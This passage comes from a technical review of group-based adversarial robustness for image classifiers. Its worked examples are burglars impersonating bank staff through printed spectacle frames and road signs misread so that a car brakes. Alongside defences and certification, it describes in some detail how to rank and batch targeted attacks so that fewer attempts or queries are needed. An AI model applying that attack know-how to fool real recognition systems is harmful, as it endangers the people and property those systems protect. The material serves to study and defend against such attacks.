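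A second gang succeeds on only three of the nine pairs: burglar 1 with Anna, burglar 2 with Ben and burglar 3 with Carla. It can still open the vault under either rule. The first gang succeeds on five pairs, so the pairwise success rate ranks the two gangs in the wrong order for a vault that checks everyone at once.

In larger groups, a tester can't find the largest matching by eye, but standard algorithms find it quickly once the tester knows which pairs work. The tester can check the result with Kőnig's theorem, by which the largest matching has as many pairs as there are people in the smallest set, burglars and staff combined, that includes at least one member of every workable pair. In the first gang, every workable pair includes burglar 1 or Anna, so no matching has more than two pairs.

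Lin and colleagues measured the effect of the two rules on real faces, using one adversarially trained face classifier and K = 3. They randomly chose five burglars and five staff members, and repeated this for a total of four selections. For each selection, they tried every combination of one test photograph per burglar and calculated the share of combinations that failed to open the vault.

| Burglars and staff | Robustness, one face at a time | Robustness, all faces at once |
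|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Choice 2 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Choice 3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Choice 4 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The first two choices look about equally dangerous when the gang presents one face at a time, with success rates of 75% and 73%. Requiring all the faces at once lowers these rates to 62% for choice 1 and 28% for choice 2. So for 45% of the combinations in choice 2, the burglars could imitate all three staff members, but only by using the same burglar more than once. We would expect this if one or two burglars did most of the imitating. Choice 3 is safer than choice 4 under one rule and less safe under the other.

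All eight scores come from the same classifier. A bank facing choice 2 could more than double its robustness by changing how the vault checks faces, without retraining the classifier. A single robustness score for the vault is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the people and states the rule.

### Choosing which pair to try

To fill in a table of workable pairs, a tester runs a full targeted attack for each pair, so 50 burglars and 10 staff members require 500 attacks. Lin and colleagues overstate the difficulty for a tester when they argue that this would be impractical in a large organisation such as Dresdner Bank, which has 50,659 employees. Five burglars would make 253,295 pairs, which one graphics card could attack in about 19 hours at the speed the team measured on faces, though a classifier with that many classes would be slower.

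An attacker who wants to stop as soon as he has K successes can save effort by trying the most promising pairs first. Lin and colleagues estimate how promising a pair is in three ways:

- *Validation success rate.* The attacker runs targeted attacks beforehand on other photographs of the same burglars and records how often each burglar passes for each staff member. He then starts with the pair of people that has the highest rate. This method, which the paper calls a prior, needs no photograph from the day itself, so the burglars do not have to hold a pose.
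- *Loss before any change.* The attacker runs each unaltered photograph through the classifier once and computes the MD loss, which measures how far a target's logit falls short of the others. A smaller loss suggests an easier target.
- *Loss after one step.* The attacker takes a single step of the attack towards each staff member and then computes the same loss. A pair on which one step makes good progress moves up the list.

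After each success, the search drops every remaining pair that involves the staff member who was just imitated. Without this rule, a gang that found Anna easy to imitate might spend its next four attempts imitating her.

The three measures require very different amounts of computation beforehand. For 50 burglars and 10 staff members, computing the loss before any change takes 50 runs of the classifier, because one run gives the logits of every target. Computing the loss after one step takes 500 gradient steps, about as many as five full attacks of 100 rounds. Measuring validation success rates takes 500 full attacks multiplied by the number of validation photographs per burglar, which is more work than attacking every pair on the day. It is worthwhile only if the attacker has plenty of time beforehand or plans to reuse the rates.

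The team also combined the validation rate with either loss by ranking pairs on

(1 − validation success rate) × MD loss

and trying the smallest product first. Suppose one pair has a success rate of 0.6 and a loss of 4, and another has a rate of 0.1 and a loss of 3. The loss alone would put the second pair first. The products are 1.6 and 2.7, so the combined ranking starts with the first pair. If the success rates are close to zero everywhere, the first factor stays near 1 and the combined ranking barely differs from the ranking by loss.

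### When the likeliest pair is the wrong one

Trying the likeliest pair first can backfire when each burglar can count as only one person, though it is sensible when a burglar may imitate several. Suppose two burglars must imitate Anna and Ben together to open a vault. Burglar 1 passes for Anna with certainty and for Ben with probability 0.99, while burglar 2 can pass only for Anna, also with probability 0.99. If the gang assigns burglar 1 to Anna first, as the likeliest pair, the plan fails because burglar 2 cannot pass for Ben. Assigning burglar 1 to Ben and burglar 2 to Anna opens the vault with probability 0.98, if the two attempts are independent.

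Computer scientists have studied this problem as *stochastic matching*, motivated by kidney exchange and online dating. *Greedy algorithm for stochastic matching is a 2-approximation* (Adamczyk, 2010) analyses a version in which each pair has a known chance of success, each person tolerates a limited number of tries, and a successful pair leaves the pool for good. Adamczyk proves that always trying the remaining pair most likely to succeed yields, on average, at least half as many matches as the best possible strategy.

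The theorem concerns the average number of matches, but a joint goal depends on the chance of reaching K matches, so half as many matches may be useless to a burglar. In the example with Anna and Ben, the greedy plan always makes one match and the better plan makes 1.98 on average. The greedy plan therefore meets the guarantee but never opens the vault.

*Improved bounds for stochastic matching* (2010) also covers a version in which people try several pairs in each round, with nobody in two pairs at once. This resembles several burglars standing before the camera together. Finding the best strategy for this version is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

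A tester can avoid the dead end more easily than a burglar, because finding a workable pair on a computer does not commit anyone to it. The tester can record every workable pair and check after each new one whether the pairs found so far contain a matching of size K. Lin and colleagues tested a vault that requires everybody to appear at once, but they do not explain whether their search could reassign a burglar after a success.

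### How many attempts the rankings save

The team compared the rankings with choosing pairs at random. The random search also dropped staff members once a burglar had imitated them, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order in which pairs were tried. For each choice of S and T, the team repeatedly drew one test photograph per attacker and counted the targeted attacks needed to imitate K different targets. K ranged from 5 to 45 on the PubFig faces and from 2 to 8 on ImageNet, where the 1,000 object classes were used in place of people.

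The main experiments allowed one attacker to imitate several targets. In one ImageNet variant, at least one of the K people had to come from a group of five managers. The search tried anyone until it had K − 1 successes, then tried only managers if it still lacked one. In a second ImageNet variant, the system had to receive all K faces at once.

The table gives attempts as a percentage of those needed with random choice. Each range probably covers the different values of K, since the published averages pool the photographs and the choices of S and T.

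| Data and rule | Validation success rate alone | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig faces, one at a time | 13.48–60.25% | 12.41–49.19% |
| ImageNet, L2, one at a time | 23.84–92.63% | 0.79–4.53% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, one at a time | 10.92–89.00% | 1.26–9.40% |
| ImageNet, L2, with a manager | | 0.89–3.41% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, with a manager | | 2.81–9.40% |
| ImageNet, L2, all at once | | 0.95–3.55% |
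| ImageNet, L-infinity, all at once | | 2.99–6.74% |

Every ranking beat random choice, and ranking by validation success rate alone was the weakest. Taking one step before computing the loss helped, except on ImageNet under the L-infinity budget with small K. Combining the loss with the validation rate helped on faces but made almost no difference on ImageNet. The order of the strategies was the same in both variants.

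The difference between the datasets probably comes from how often attacks succeed. PubFig leaves about 13 validation photographs per person, and many pairs succeed often enough to distinguish the pairs in 13 trials. On the defended ImageNet models, attacks at a random target hardly ever worked, so about a dozen trials will give a success rate of zero for most pairs. Those zeros provide little information about which pair to try and leave the combined ranking almost unchanged.

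The reduction in attempts from ranking also looks larger when few pairs work. If M of N pairs work, a random search needs (N + 1) / (M + 1) attempts on average to find the first. With 5 workable pairs among 500, that is 83.5 attempts, so a perfect ranking, which needs one, would take 1.2% as many. With 250 workable pairs, a random search needs about two attempts, so even a perfect ranking would take 50% as many. The 0.79% figure on ImageNet therefore reflects both how badly random search does there and how good the ranking is.

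Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that burglars would need up to 99% fewer attempts, but that figure comes from ImageNet objects. On faces, the reduction ranged from about 51% to 88%, which is still a substantial help to an attacker.

ImageNet is an imperfect substitute for faces in other ways. Its classes range from animals to vehicles, while faces share one layout, so it may be easier to rank promising pairs above hopeless ones for objects than for faces. The ImageNet attacks could also change every pixel, while the face attacks changed only eyeglass frames. The team tested the manager rule and the all-at-once rule only on ImageNet, so how much those rules would save for faces is unknown.

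### Attempts that count and trials that don't

The savings apply only to gangs that could have succeeded. Lin and colleagues kept a draw of photographs only if it contained at least K achievable misreadings for different targets, and left out a value of K if fewer than 1% of draws qualified. This is reasonable for comparing search orders, because a search that can't succeed has no finishing time. But the reported averages may describe only a small, unusually vulnerable share of draws.

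An attacker doesn't know in advance whether his draw contains a pair that opens the vault. Suppose each draw has 500 pairs and only 10% of draws contain a workable one, which takes 100 attempts to find in random order or 4 in ranked order. The ranking saves 96% of the attempts in those draws. But an attacker who never gives up tries all 500 pairs in the other draws, so his overall average only falls from 460 attempts to 450, a saving of 2%. The ranking helps him much more if he gives up early. After ten failures he can be fairly sure that the draw has no workable pair, and stopping there cuts his average to about nine attempts.

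The attempts in these experiments also wouldn't trigger an alarm. Lin and colleagues counted one run of a white-box attack, with its hundreds of gradient steps, as one attempt. A burglar with white-box access to a deterministic classifier can do all these runs at home, where failures use computing time but alert nobody, and approach the camera only with disguises that he knows will work. Attempts at the camera matter when he can't predict the result, perhaps because the printed spectacles look different under the bank's lights, but the experiments didn't measure such attempts.

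Even for attempts of the right kind, the average number needed doesn't show how often an attacker opens a vault before its alarm sounds. Suppose the alarm sounds after ten attempts. A strategy that always needs 20 never opens the vault in time, while one that needs 5 on half the nights and 35 on the others succeeds half the time, though both average 20. Lin and colleagues argue that fewer attempts give the attacker a larger advantage in their security experiment, but that experiment has no limit on attempts. To turn the counts into a group-based robustness score, a tester would set a limit and report the share of all draws in which the attacker fails to reach K within it, including draws in which the attacker can't reach K at all.

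### Batch attacks

The idea of ranking inputs before attacking them predates the vault example. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who has a large pool of images and wants as many successful alterations as possible from a limited number of queries. The attacker has *black-box access*, meaning he can send images to the target model and read its scores but cannot see its parameters. Each query costs money and may attract attention.

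Their attacker also has models of his own for the same task, and works in two phases.

1. He alters every image to fool his own models. He ranks the results by how many of those models each one fools and then by how few PGD steps it took, and sends each altered image to the target model once. Some of them fool it immediately.
2. For the images that failed, he uses the scores from that one query to compute how far each is from success. He then runs a longer search with many queries, starting with the image that has the lowest loss.

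Suya and colleagues compared this order with a random order and with an ideal order that no attacker could know in advance. The CIFAR-10 model was adversarially trained, and any wrong label counted as a success. The ImageNet model had ordinary training, and the attacker's target for each image was the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

| Successes wanted | Two-phase ranking | Random order | Ideal order |
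|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 1,000 images | 20 queries | 24,054 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 of 1,000 images | 826 | 251,917 | 108 |
| ImageNet, 1 of 100 images | 28 | 15,046 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 10 of 100 images | 78,844 | 285,855 | 34,949 |

Most of the reduction in queries in the first row comes from trying each altered image once before starting any long search. An attacker who sent the same altered CIFAR-10 images in random order, one query each, would need about 101 queries for ten successes. Ranking the images lowers that to 20, and the division into phases accounts for the rest of the reduction in the first row.

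Comparing a ranking with the ideal order is useful, but Lin and colleagues' results lack this comparison. The ranking needed at most about twice as many queries as the ideal order for the first ten CIFAR-10 images, but nearly eight times as many for the first hundred. For the vault, each attempt adds at most one staff member, so the ideal number of attempts is K whenever success is possible. Dividing the measured attempts by K would show how much a better ranking could help, regardless of how badly random choice does.

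The two studies differ on whether the loss on an unaltered ImageNet image predicts how easily an attack will succeed. When Suya and colleagues ranked original ImageNet images by this loss and skipped the first phase, finding one success took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 in random order. They suspect that the model had overfitted to natural images, which would make its scores on them a poor predictor of how many queries an attack needs. Ranking by the same kind of loss worked well on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where it reduced the queries needed for ten successes from 25,005 to 1,070. Lin and colleagues' ImageNet models were also adversarially trained, which may explain why the loss was a better predictor in their study. Lin and colleagues also ranked many targets for each image, and a classifier's logits may distinguish easy targets from hard ones more reliably than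 easy images from hard ones.

The goals also differ. A batch attacker counts altered images, so ten signs all classified as "stop" are ten successes. This suits an attacker who wants to cause congestion, a goal that a list of class pairs can't express. For the vault, the same ranking might return ten photographs that all pass for the same staff member, Anna. Lin and colleagues' rule of dropping a staff member after one success adapts the method to a joint goal. If the vault requires everybody to appear at once, the attacker also has to keep track of the burglars.

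## Training a classifier against chosen confusions

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to label every altered input correctly. A defender who knows the attacker's goal only needs to prevent the errors that help the attacker. For example, an attacker who wants a car to brake hard fails if the car's classifier reads an altered 120 km/h sign as 100 km/h, and a bank is not harmed if its camera mistakes one burglar for another. Lin and colleagues therefore train a model to classify unaltered inputs correctly, but allow it to misclassify altered ones as long as the error does not help the attacker.

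### Why a defender might ask for less

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs unevenly across classes. *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari, 2019) compared the errors of adversarially and conventionally trained networks for each pair of classes. The two kinds differed most on classes that resemble each other. The correlation between this difference and the distance between the classes was −0.88 on MNIST and −0.65 on CIFAR-10, but only −0.35 on CIFAR-100 and −0.22 on a small version of ImageNet.

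They also trained networks on two classes at a time. Adversarial training did much more damage to a network telling cats from dogs than to one telling airplanes from horses. When the two classes had a size ratio of 0.3, the cat-and-dog network did no better than guessing.

A defender who can tolerate confusions between similar classes may thus avoid much of the downside. How much depends on whether the harmless confusions are also the ones between classes that look alike. They mostly are for animals and vehicles, but the match is poor for road signs. A 120 km/h sign looks about as much like a 20 km/h sign as like a 100 km/h sign, but only misreading it as 20 km/h makes a car brake hard.

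### The model that never says "stop"

A defense can also block the confusions in the attacker's goal set without being useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test photographs show stop signs. A model that can never output "stop" prevents every attack that tries to produce that label, and it loses at most two percentage points of accuracy. But it also misclassifies every real stop sign, so a car relying on it would drive past them.

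To exclude such models, Lin and colleagues ask a defence to do better than existing ones on three measures at once:

- group-based robustness against the attacker's goal;
- accuracy on all unaltered inputs;
- accuracy on unaltered inputs from the target classes.

The last measure detects the model that never predicts "stop", but only if the tester checks each class separately. For the braking attacker, Lin and colleagues pool all seven kinds of target sign. If stop signs make up a tenth of that pool, a model that misses all of them can still score 90%. A tester should report the result for the worst target class alongside the average.

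### Two kinds of training image in each batch

The defence of Lin and colleagues trains a network on small batches of images, adjusting its parameters after each batch. Every batch has two parts. One contains unaltered images from all classes, which the network learns to label correctly by minimizing the standard cross-entropy loss. The other contains only images from the source classes, and an attack using MDMUL alters each of them towards its target set. MDMUL needs one search per image, however many targets there are. The sizes of the two parts roughly follow the proportions in the training data.

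On the altered images, the network minimizes a loss called MDTRAIN:

MDTRAIN = κ · Σ over t ∈ T of ReLU(Z_t + δ − M)

Here M is the highest logit outside T, δ is again a tiny constant, and κ is a weight the defender chooses. The loss adds up the amounts by which target-class logits exceed M. It is zero when no target class has the highest logit, which means the attack has failed.

The altered 120 km/h sign from the earlier example might have logits of 5.1 for "60", 4.9 for "120", 4.2 for "100" and 3.5 for "stop". Only "60" has a higher logit than the best class outside T, so MDTRAIN is 0.2κ, and a training step lowers the logit for "60" and raises the one for "120". If "100" had a logit of 5.3 instead, the classifier would still be wrong and cross-entropy would still penalize it, but MDTRAIN would be zero because misreading the sign as "100" does not help the attacker.

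If "100" had a score of 5.0, between those of "120" and "60", the training step would raise the score of "100" even though the sign shows 120. MDTRAIN always raises the highest-scoring class outside the target set, even if that class is wrong. The classifier therefore has to learn the correct label for a 120 km/h sign from the unaltered part of the batch.

MDTRAIN also leaves almost no safety margin. With "60" at 4.89 and "120" at 4.90, the loss is zero and no longer pushes them apart, yet a slightly better attack could reverse their order. A defender could replace δ with a larger number, such as 1, so that the loss reaches zero only when the best harmless class leads by at least that much.

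A larger κ gives the altered images more influence, which should raise group-based robustness and lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Lin and colleagues state this, but then contradict it by suggesting a large κ to defenders who want very high accuracy and only some group-based robustness, when those defenders need a small one. In their experiments, they tried a range of values on validation data and kept one that let the model beat existing defences on all three measures.

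### Results on road signs

For the braking attacker, Lin and colleagues used a ResNet and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They trained the network for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, with *free adversarial training*, which reduces computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the altered image and the model. They then switched to their own method for another 50 epochs. For comparison, they used the 100 networks from their correlation study, which had received free adversarial training for all 100 epochs. They attacked every model with the exhaustive targeted attack.

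One epoch after the switch, average accuracy and group-based robustness had risen above those of the comparison networks, while accuracy on the target classes was about the same. Both accuracies kept improving with further training, and robustness stayed at its new level.

The comparison is stronger than one would expect from a single defended network, because the 100 comparison networks show how much robustness varies with the random seed, and the defended network was more robust than all of them. If the new method had no effect, the chance of the defended network ranking first would be about 1 in 101.

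It is less clear which part of the method caused the improvement, because the switch changed the loss, the choice of images to attack and the share of unaltered images in each batch at once. The extra unaltered images alone could account for the higher accuracy. Lin and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on the same two-part batches but with cross-entropy on the altered images, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of MDTRAIN.

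### Results on faces

The face experiment used the vault goal with three members of staff. Lin and colleagues began with a classifier trained for five epochs with an existing defence, which uses faces altered inside a rectangular patch. For each of the four choices of burglars and staff described earlier, they trained a copy of this classifier for one more epoch with their own method. They also trained the original classifier for one more epoch with the existing defence, so that both versions had six epochs in total. The attacks again altered the frames of spectacles.

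The table shows robustness when the vault scans one face at a time, followed by the share of unaltered staff photographs that each six-epoch model recognised.

| Burglars and staff | Robustness, five general epochs | Robustness, six general epochs | Robustness, five general and one selective | Staff recognised, six general | Staff recognised, with selective epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
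| Choice 2 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Choice 3 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Choice 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The paper's abstract gives an increase in robustness of up to 3.52 times, which comes from comparing the selective model for choice 1 with the classifier that had one fewer epoch of training. Compared with the general model, which had equal training, the gain is about 2.9 times, from 0.31 to 0.89. For the other three choices, the equal-training gains are 1.7, 1.8 and 1.2 times. The burglars' success rate is perhaps easier to interpret. It drops from 69% to 11% for choice 1 and from 32% to 16% for choice 4.

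When the vault scans all the faces at once, the general model with six epochs already scores 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98 for choices 2 to 4, so there is less to gain. The selective models raise these scores to 0.91, 0.99 and 1.00. Choice 1 is again the exception, and its score rises from 0.37 to 0.99.

These are single training runs, and the classifier's robustness to a given gang seems to be unstable. One more epoch of the existing defence lowered robustness for choice 3 from 0.84 to 0.55 and raised it for choice 2 from 0.27 to 0.38. A gain of 16 points, as in choice 4, could come partly from such swings. But the selective model beat both general models for all four choices and under both vault rules, which is unlikely to be luck alone.

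Average accuracy stayed at 98–99% throughout. Accuracy on staff fell from 0.97 to 0.92 in choice 1 and from 1.00 to 0.97 in choice 4, although Lin and colleagues write that it was no worse than the baselines'. The test set for choice 1 has only 38 photographs of staff, so that drop amounts to two photographs and may be chance. If the drop is real, it matters for a vault that needs three people. Assuming independent errors, the camera would recognise all three real staff members 92% of the time with the general model and 78% with the selective one.

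MDTRAIN's selective training is also stricter than protecting the vault requires, because it penalizes every burglar who passes for any member of staff, even though one or two impersonations do not open the vault. A loss designed for the joint goal could leave out a single staff member whom every burglar can imitate, so that the network's capacity is used to prevent impersonation of the others.

### Splitting the task by family

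Ma and colleagues change the network's structure instead of its loss. They train the coarse network and the fine networks of their split models separately, with adversarial training or TRADES. The probability of a class y in family z is the product of the two answers:

P(y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The label is the class with the highest product. The idea is that one network can specialize in the confusions that matter.

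The next table compares the CIFAR-10 scores given earlier with the results on larger sets of classes. It also shows the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The scores for full CIFAR-100 come from the longest attack, with 200 rounds per target, on 1,000 test images.

| Data and training | Group robustness, single network | Group robustness, split | Unaltered accuracy, single | Unaltered accuracy, split |
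|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 72.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.8% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, adversarial | 42.2% | 52.3% | 62.0% | 57.5% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, TRADES | 48.0% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 24.0% | 24.4% | 58.6% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.8% | 28.9% | 57.1% | 46.6% |

The gain of about 10 points on the 25-class subset is substantial. On full CIFAR-100, the gain is only 0.4 points, or four images out of 1,000, though Ma and colleagues call it significant. The split design also lowers ordinary accuracy there by 10 points. With TRADES and a shorter attack of 20 rounds, the split network did slightly worse than the single one, at 29.2% against 30.0%.

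The design also needs more networks as the number of families grows. CIFAR-100 has 20 families, so it needs 21 networks. At 4.9 million parameters each, they total 103 million, four times the single network's 25.6 million. On CIFAR-10, the three small networks total 14.7 million parameters, fewer than the single network's 21.3 million. On the 25-class subset, the six networks total 29.4 million, slightly more than the single network, although Ma and colleagues write that the single network is larger there too. Size may therefore explain a little of the gain on the subset.

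Multiplying the coarse and fine networks' scores lets an attacker cause errors through the fine networks as well as the coarse one. Suppose the coarse network gives an altered photograph of a cat 0.6 for "animal" and 0.4 for "vehicle". If the animal network splits its score among several animals and gives "cat" 0.4, the product is 0.24. The vehicle network was trained only on vehicles and can output only vehicle labels. If it gives "truck" 0.9, the product is 0.36, and the final label is "truck" even though the coarse network correctly scored "animal" higher.

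The attacks on CIFAR-100 fit this account. The adversarially trained split network resisted attacks on 30.0% of images when the attacker designed them using only the coarse network, and on 24.4% when he used the whole system. With ordinary training, the split network resisted none of the attacks designed on the coarse network and 3.3% of those designed on the whole system. Because the stronger attack depended on the training, a tester should run both. An operator who only needs the family could remove the weakness by using the coarse network's answer directly.

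Families also cannot express every goal. Putting two classes in different families treats confusions in both directions as harmful, even when only one is a threat, such as a student passing for an instructor. Under the braking goal, reading 120 as 100 is harmless, and so is each further step down through 80, 70, 60, 50 and 30. If every harmless confusion has to stay inside a family, all these signs belong to one family, and the goal no longer counts reading 120 as 30 as harmful. MDTRAIN can express both goals because each source class can have its own target set.

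### Attacking the right labels during training

Ma and colleagues also tested a simpler form of selective training on a single network. They altered each training image towards a random label outside its family and trained the network to give the correct label. On CIFAR-100, this network correctly classified 64.7% of unaltered images, six points more than the network given ordinary adversarial training. After a long untargeted attack, it still placed 40.8% of images in the right family, compared with 37.0% for the other network.

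The group attack reversed the order of the two networks. The selectively trained network resisted the attack on 21.0% of images, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary one. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the gap was wider, at 38.5% compared with 42.9%. Training only against harmful confusions can therefore protect against them less than training against all confusions does.

Random targets are a likely reason. A CIFAR-100 image has 95 possible labels outside its family, and altering the image probably can't make the network choose most of them, so the network is seldom trained on an alteration that could fool it. MDMUL gives more weight to the targets that the network is close to choosing, which should produce more useful training images. Lin and colleagues did not try random targets in training, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

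### Weighting confusions by their cost

MDTRAIN treats every pair of classes as either harmful or harmless. A cost matrix can grade them. Terzi and colleagues measure how far a prediction is from the correct label by the cost of moving its probability back there. With a known correct label y, this comes to the expected cost of the error:

cost = Σ over k of P(k | x) · C(y, k)

where C(y, k) is the harm of reading class y as class k. In one of their small examples, the costs of confusing the first class with the two others are 10 and 0.01. A prediction that gives the costly class a probability of 1% and the cheap one 9% has an expected cost of 0.1009, and the costly class accounts for over 99% of it. The attack that generates the training images follows these costs, so it concentrates on confusions that the defender considers serious. Their definition requires a symmetric matrix, which means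 that it cannot distinguish a 120 km/h sign read as "stop" from a stop sign read as 120.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, use costs to protect a chosen class and accept some loss on the others. They report much better accuracy than existing models on the protected classes under attack, and about the same average accuracy without an attack.

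The direction of a confusion matters because a defence has to cover the source class whose inputs the attacker will alter, as well as the target class he wants. The paper's motivating example is a dollar-bill reader that should be most reliable on large denominations, because an attacker would profit most there. However, a criminal who wants to pass a 1-dollar bill as a 100 alters the 1-dollar bill. His goal in pair notation is (1, 100), and protecting images of 100-dollar bills does nothing to stop him.

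Attacks can also help reduce critical errors that occur without an attacker. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) adds targeted alterations to the training data to move the network's decision boundaries away from these errors. It reports fewer of them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of medicines, with about the same overall accuracy.

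More recent evidence from training without an attacker is less encouraging. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways to weight or resample training examples by the cost of getting them wrong. None consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy on real datasets, and using costs clearly helped only on a synthetic one. These results may not hold with an attacker, who makes costly errors far more common than in ordinary use, but they are a reason to compare any cost-aware defence with a well-tuned one that ignores costs.

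Much of the work on class differences in adversarial training aims for balance across classes, which is not what a defender with a goal set wants. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) try to even out robustness, and *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) rebalances adversarial training for data in which some classes have few examples. The clearest example is the method of Sun and colleagues, who train a network to favour no particular wrong label when an image has been altered. They report accuracy gains of 5–10% on the weakest class. Against the braking attacker, it would be better for the network to strongly favour the harmless labels when a sign has been altered.

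### If the attacker wants something else

The main objection to all selective training is that the defender has to name S and T before the attack. Sometimes this is easy. A bank knows who may open its vault, and the maker of a self-driving car knows which signs require a halt. Source classes can be harder to name. In the face experiment of Lin and colleagues, each burglar was a class with photographs in the training data. A real bank seldom has labelled photographs of future burglars. It could train on a large group of people who are not staff, but the experiment does not show whether protection against five known people extends to strangers.

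A defender who is unsure which labels to include in the target set T can enlarge it, but this reduces the method's advantage. If T contains every wrong label, only the correct class is outside it, so MDTRAIN penalizes any wrong label that overtakes the correct one. This is nearly the same as ordinary adversarial training.

Leaving confusions out can be dangerous even if the defender has guessed the attacker correctly. For a 30 km/h sign, the braking attacker's target set contains only the three signs that require a halt. A reading of 120 km/h therefore counts as harmless, and if "120" is the leading class outside the set, MDTRAIN raises its logit. The defence could thus train the network to read "120" when an attacker tries to make it read "stop", which would tell the car to speed up. The defender should list every reading that could hurt somebody, not only those that suit one imagined attacker.

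Tian and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier can no longer make a particular error. An attack had made their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassify 200 photographs of cats as dogs. They removed all dogs from the training data and trained again, so the new network could not predict "dog". The attack then failed to cause any misclassification for 119 of the 200 photographs, but it could still move the other 81 to a different wrong class. Whether the defence succeeded depends on which classes those were.

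In their other experiment, Tian and colleagues kept the dogs but reduced their protection. TRADES has a weight that sets how strongly it enforces robustness, and they lowered it from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone. The robustness of cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, while that of dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%. This helps a defender who fears only that cats will be misclassified as dogs, but it also makes it easier to fool the classifier with altered photographs of dogs.

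Errors can also concentrate in one class unintentionally. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) studied aerial images that record many wavelengths of light. On both of its hyperspectral datasets, adversarial training caused images from several classes to be mislabelled as one dominant class. In one dataset, a large share of these errors were bare soil labelled as meadow. The effect did not appear on two datasets of ordinary satellite images. Where it occurs, a defender has to check whether the dominant class belongs to the target set.

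Lin and colleagues' experiments do not show how their defended models would fare against an attacker who changes goals. They tested each model only on its own S and T, and did not report untargeted robustness. For the faces, four selective classifiers and four gangs allowed 16 pairings, of which they report four. The other 12 would have shown whether protecting a classifier against one gang weakens it against another. There is reason to expect some loss, since after the switch neither part of the batch trains the network against other attacks.

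Ma and colleagues come closest to such a test, having attacked their split networks both across families and towards any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, as shown earlier, untargeted attacks, which accept any error, succeed slightly more often against the split network than against the single one. On CIFAR-100 with TRADES, untargeted robustness falls from 26.7% for the single network to 22.0% for the split one. But protecting against chosen confusions does not always make a network weaker against untargeted attacks. On the 25-class subset, the split network is also more robust to these attacks, at 25.8% versus 24.1% with adversarial training and 32.8% versus 28.4% with TRADES.

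A defence that gives altered inputs a harmless class to fall into should be tested with an attack that takes this into account. Some recent defences add spare "dummy" classes for this purpose, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack designed to break them. The choice of attack also mattered for Ma and colleagues' penalty for errors between families, which held up under an untargeted attack but collapsed under the group attack. Lin and colleagues used the exhaustive attack on their road-sign model, but with a single loss, and their result would be more convincing if the model also withstood attacks with several losses.

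A defender can guard against attackers with other goals by adding images from all classes, altered by ordinary untargeted attacks, to each training batch. This would take more computation and probably lose some of the accuracy that selective training preserves. Without this step, reporting untargeted robustness beside the three measures would still show how much protection against other goals the network has lost. Zhang and Evans also train against chosen confusions, but they aim for a mathematical guarantee that no permitted alteration can cause those confusions.

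## Proving that a source class cannot reach the target set

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful alteration. A different loss function, more starting points or a longer run might still find one. Certified robustness removes this doubt by providing a *certificate*, a proof that no alteration within the budget makes the classifier misclassify a given input in a specified way.

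Certification methods are conservative, so a certificate guarantees that an input is safe, but an input without one may still be safe. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robustness, and attacks give an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 20% of a set of road signs and certificates cover 65%, the true robustness lies between 65% and 80%, and the remaining 15% of signs are undecided.

### Why a shorter list is easier to prove

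To certify an input of class s against every misreading, a defender has to prove that

Z_s(x′) > Z_t(x′)

for every permitted alteration x′ and every wrong label t. Against an any-target goal, only the labels in the target set T_s matter. For a 120 km/h sign and the braking attacker, the list shrinks from 42 inequalities to 7.

Removing inequalities never makes the proof harder, but how much it helps depends on which ones are removed. Suppose that every permitted alteration leaves the logit of "120" at least 0.6 above that of every useful target, but some can push it 0.4 below that of "100". The ordinary certificate fails because of "100", while the certificate against braking succeeds. If "60" were the label that could overtake "120", both would fail, no matter how many harmless labels the defender had excluded.

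Even the short list is stricter than safety requires. The attacker fails as long as some label outside T_s has a higher logit than every target, even if that label is wrong. If the logit for "60" rises above the logit for "120" but "100" remains higher than both, the car barely slows. The methods below don't take full advantage of this, so they leave some safe inputs uncertified.

### A lower bound for each costly pair

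Zhang and Evans base their certificates on a cost matrix C, where C(s, t) is the harm of classifying an input of class s as t. The target set T_s contains the labels t for which C(s, t) > 0, and the source set contains the classes that have at least one such label.

Certifying an input against t requires the smallest value that Z_s − Z_t can take within the budget. Computing it exactly for every input and target is intractable, mainly because the network's units apply the ReLU function, whose kink at zero gives the set of reachable logits an irregular shape. Zhang and Evans use a method by Wong and Kolter that encloses this shape in a larger, convex one. If the input ẑ of a unit can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the method allows the unit any output z with

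z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and (u − ℓ)z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ).

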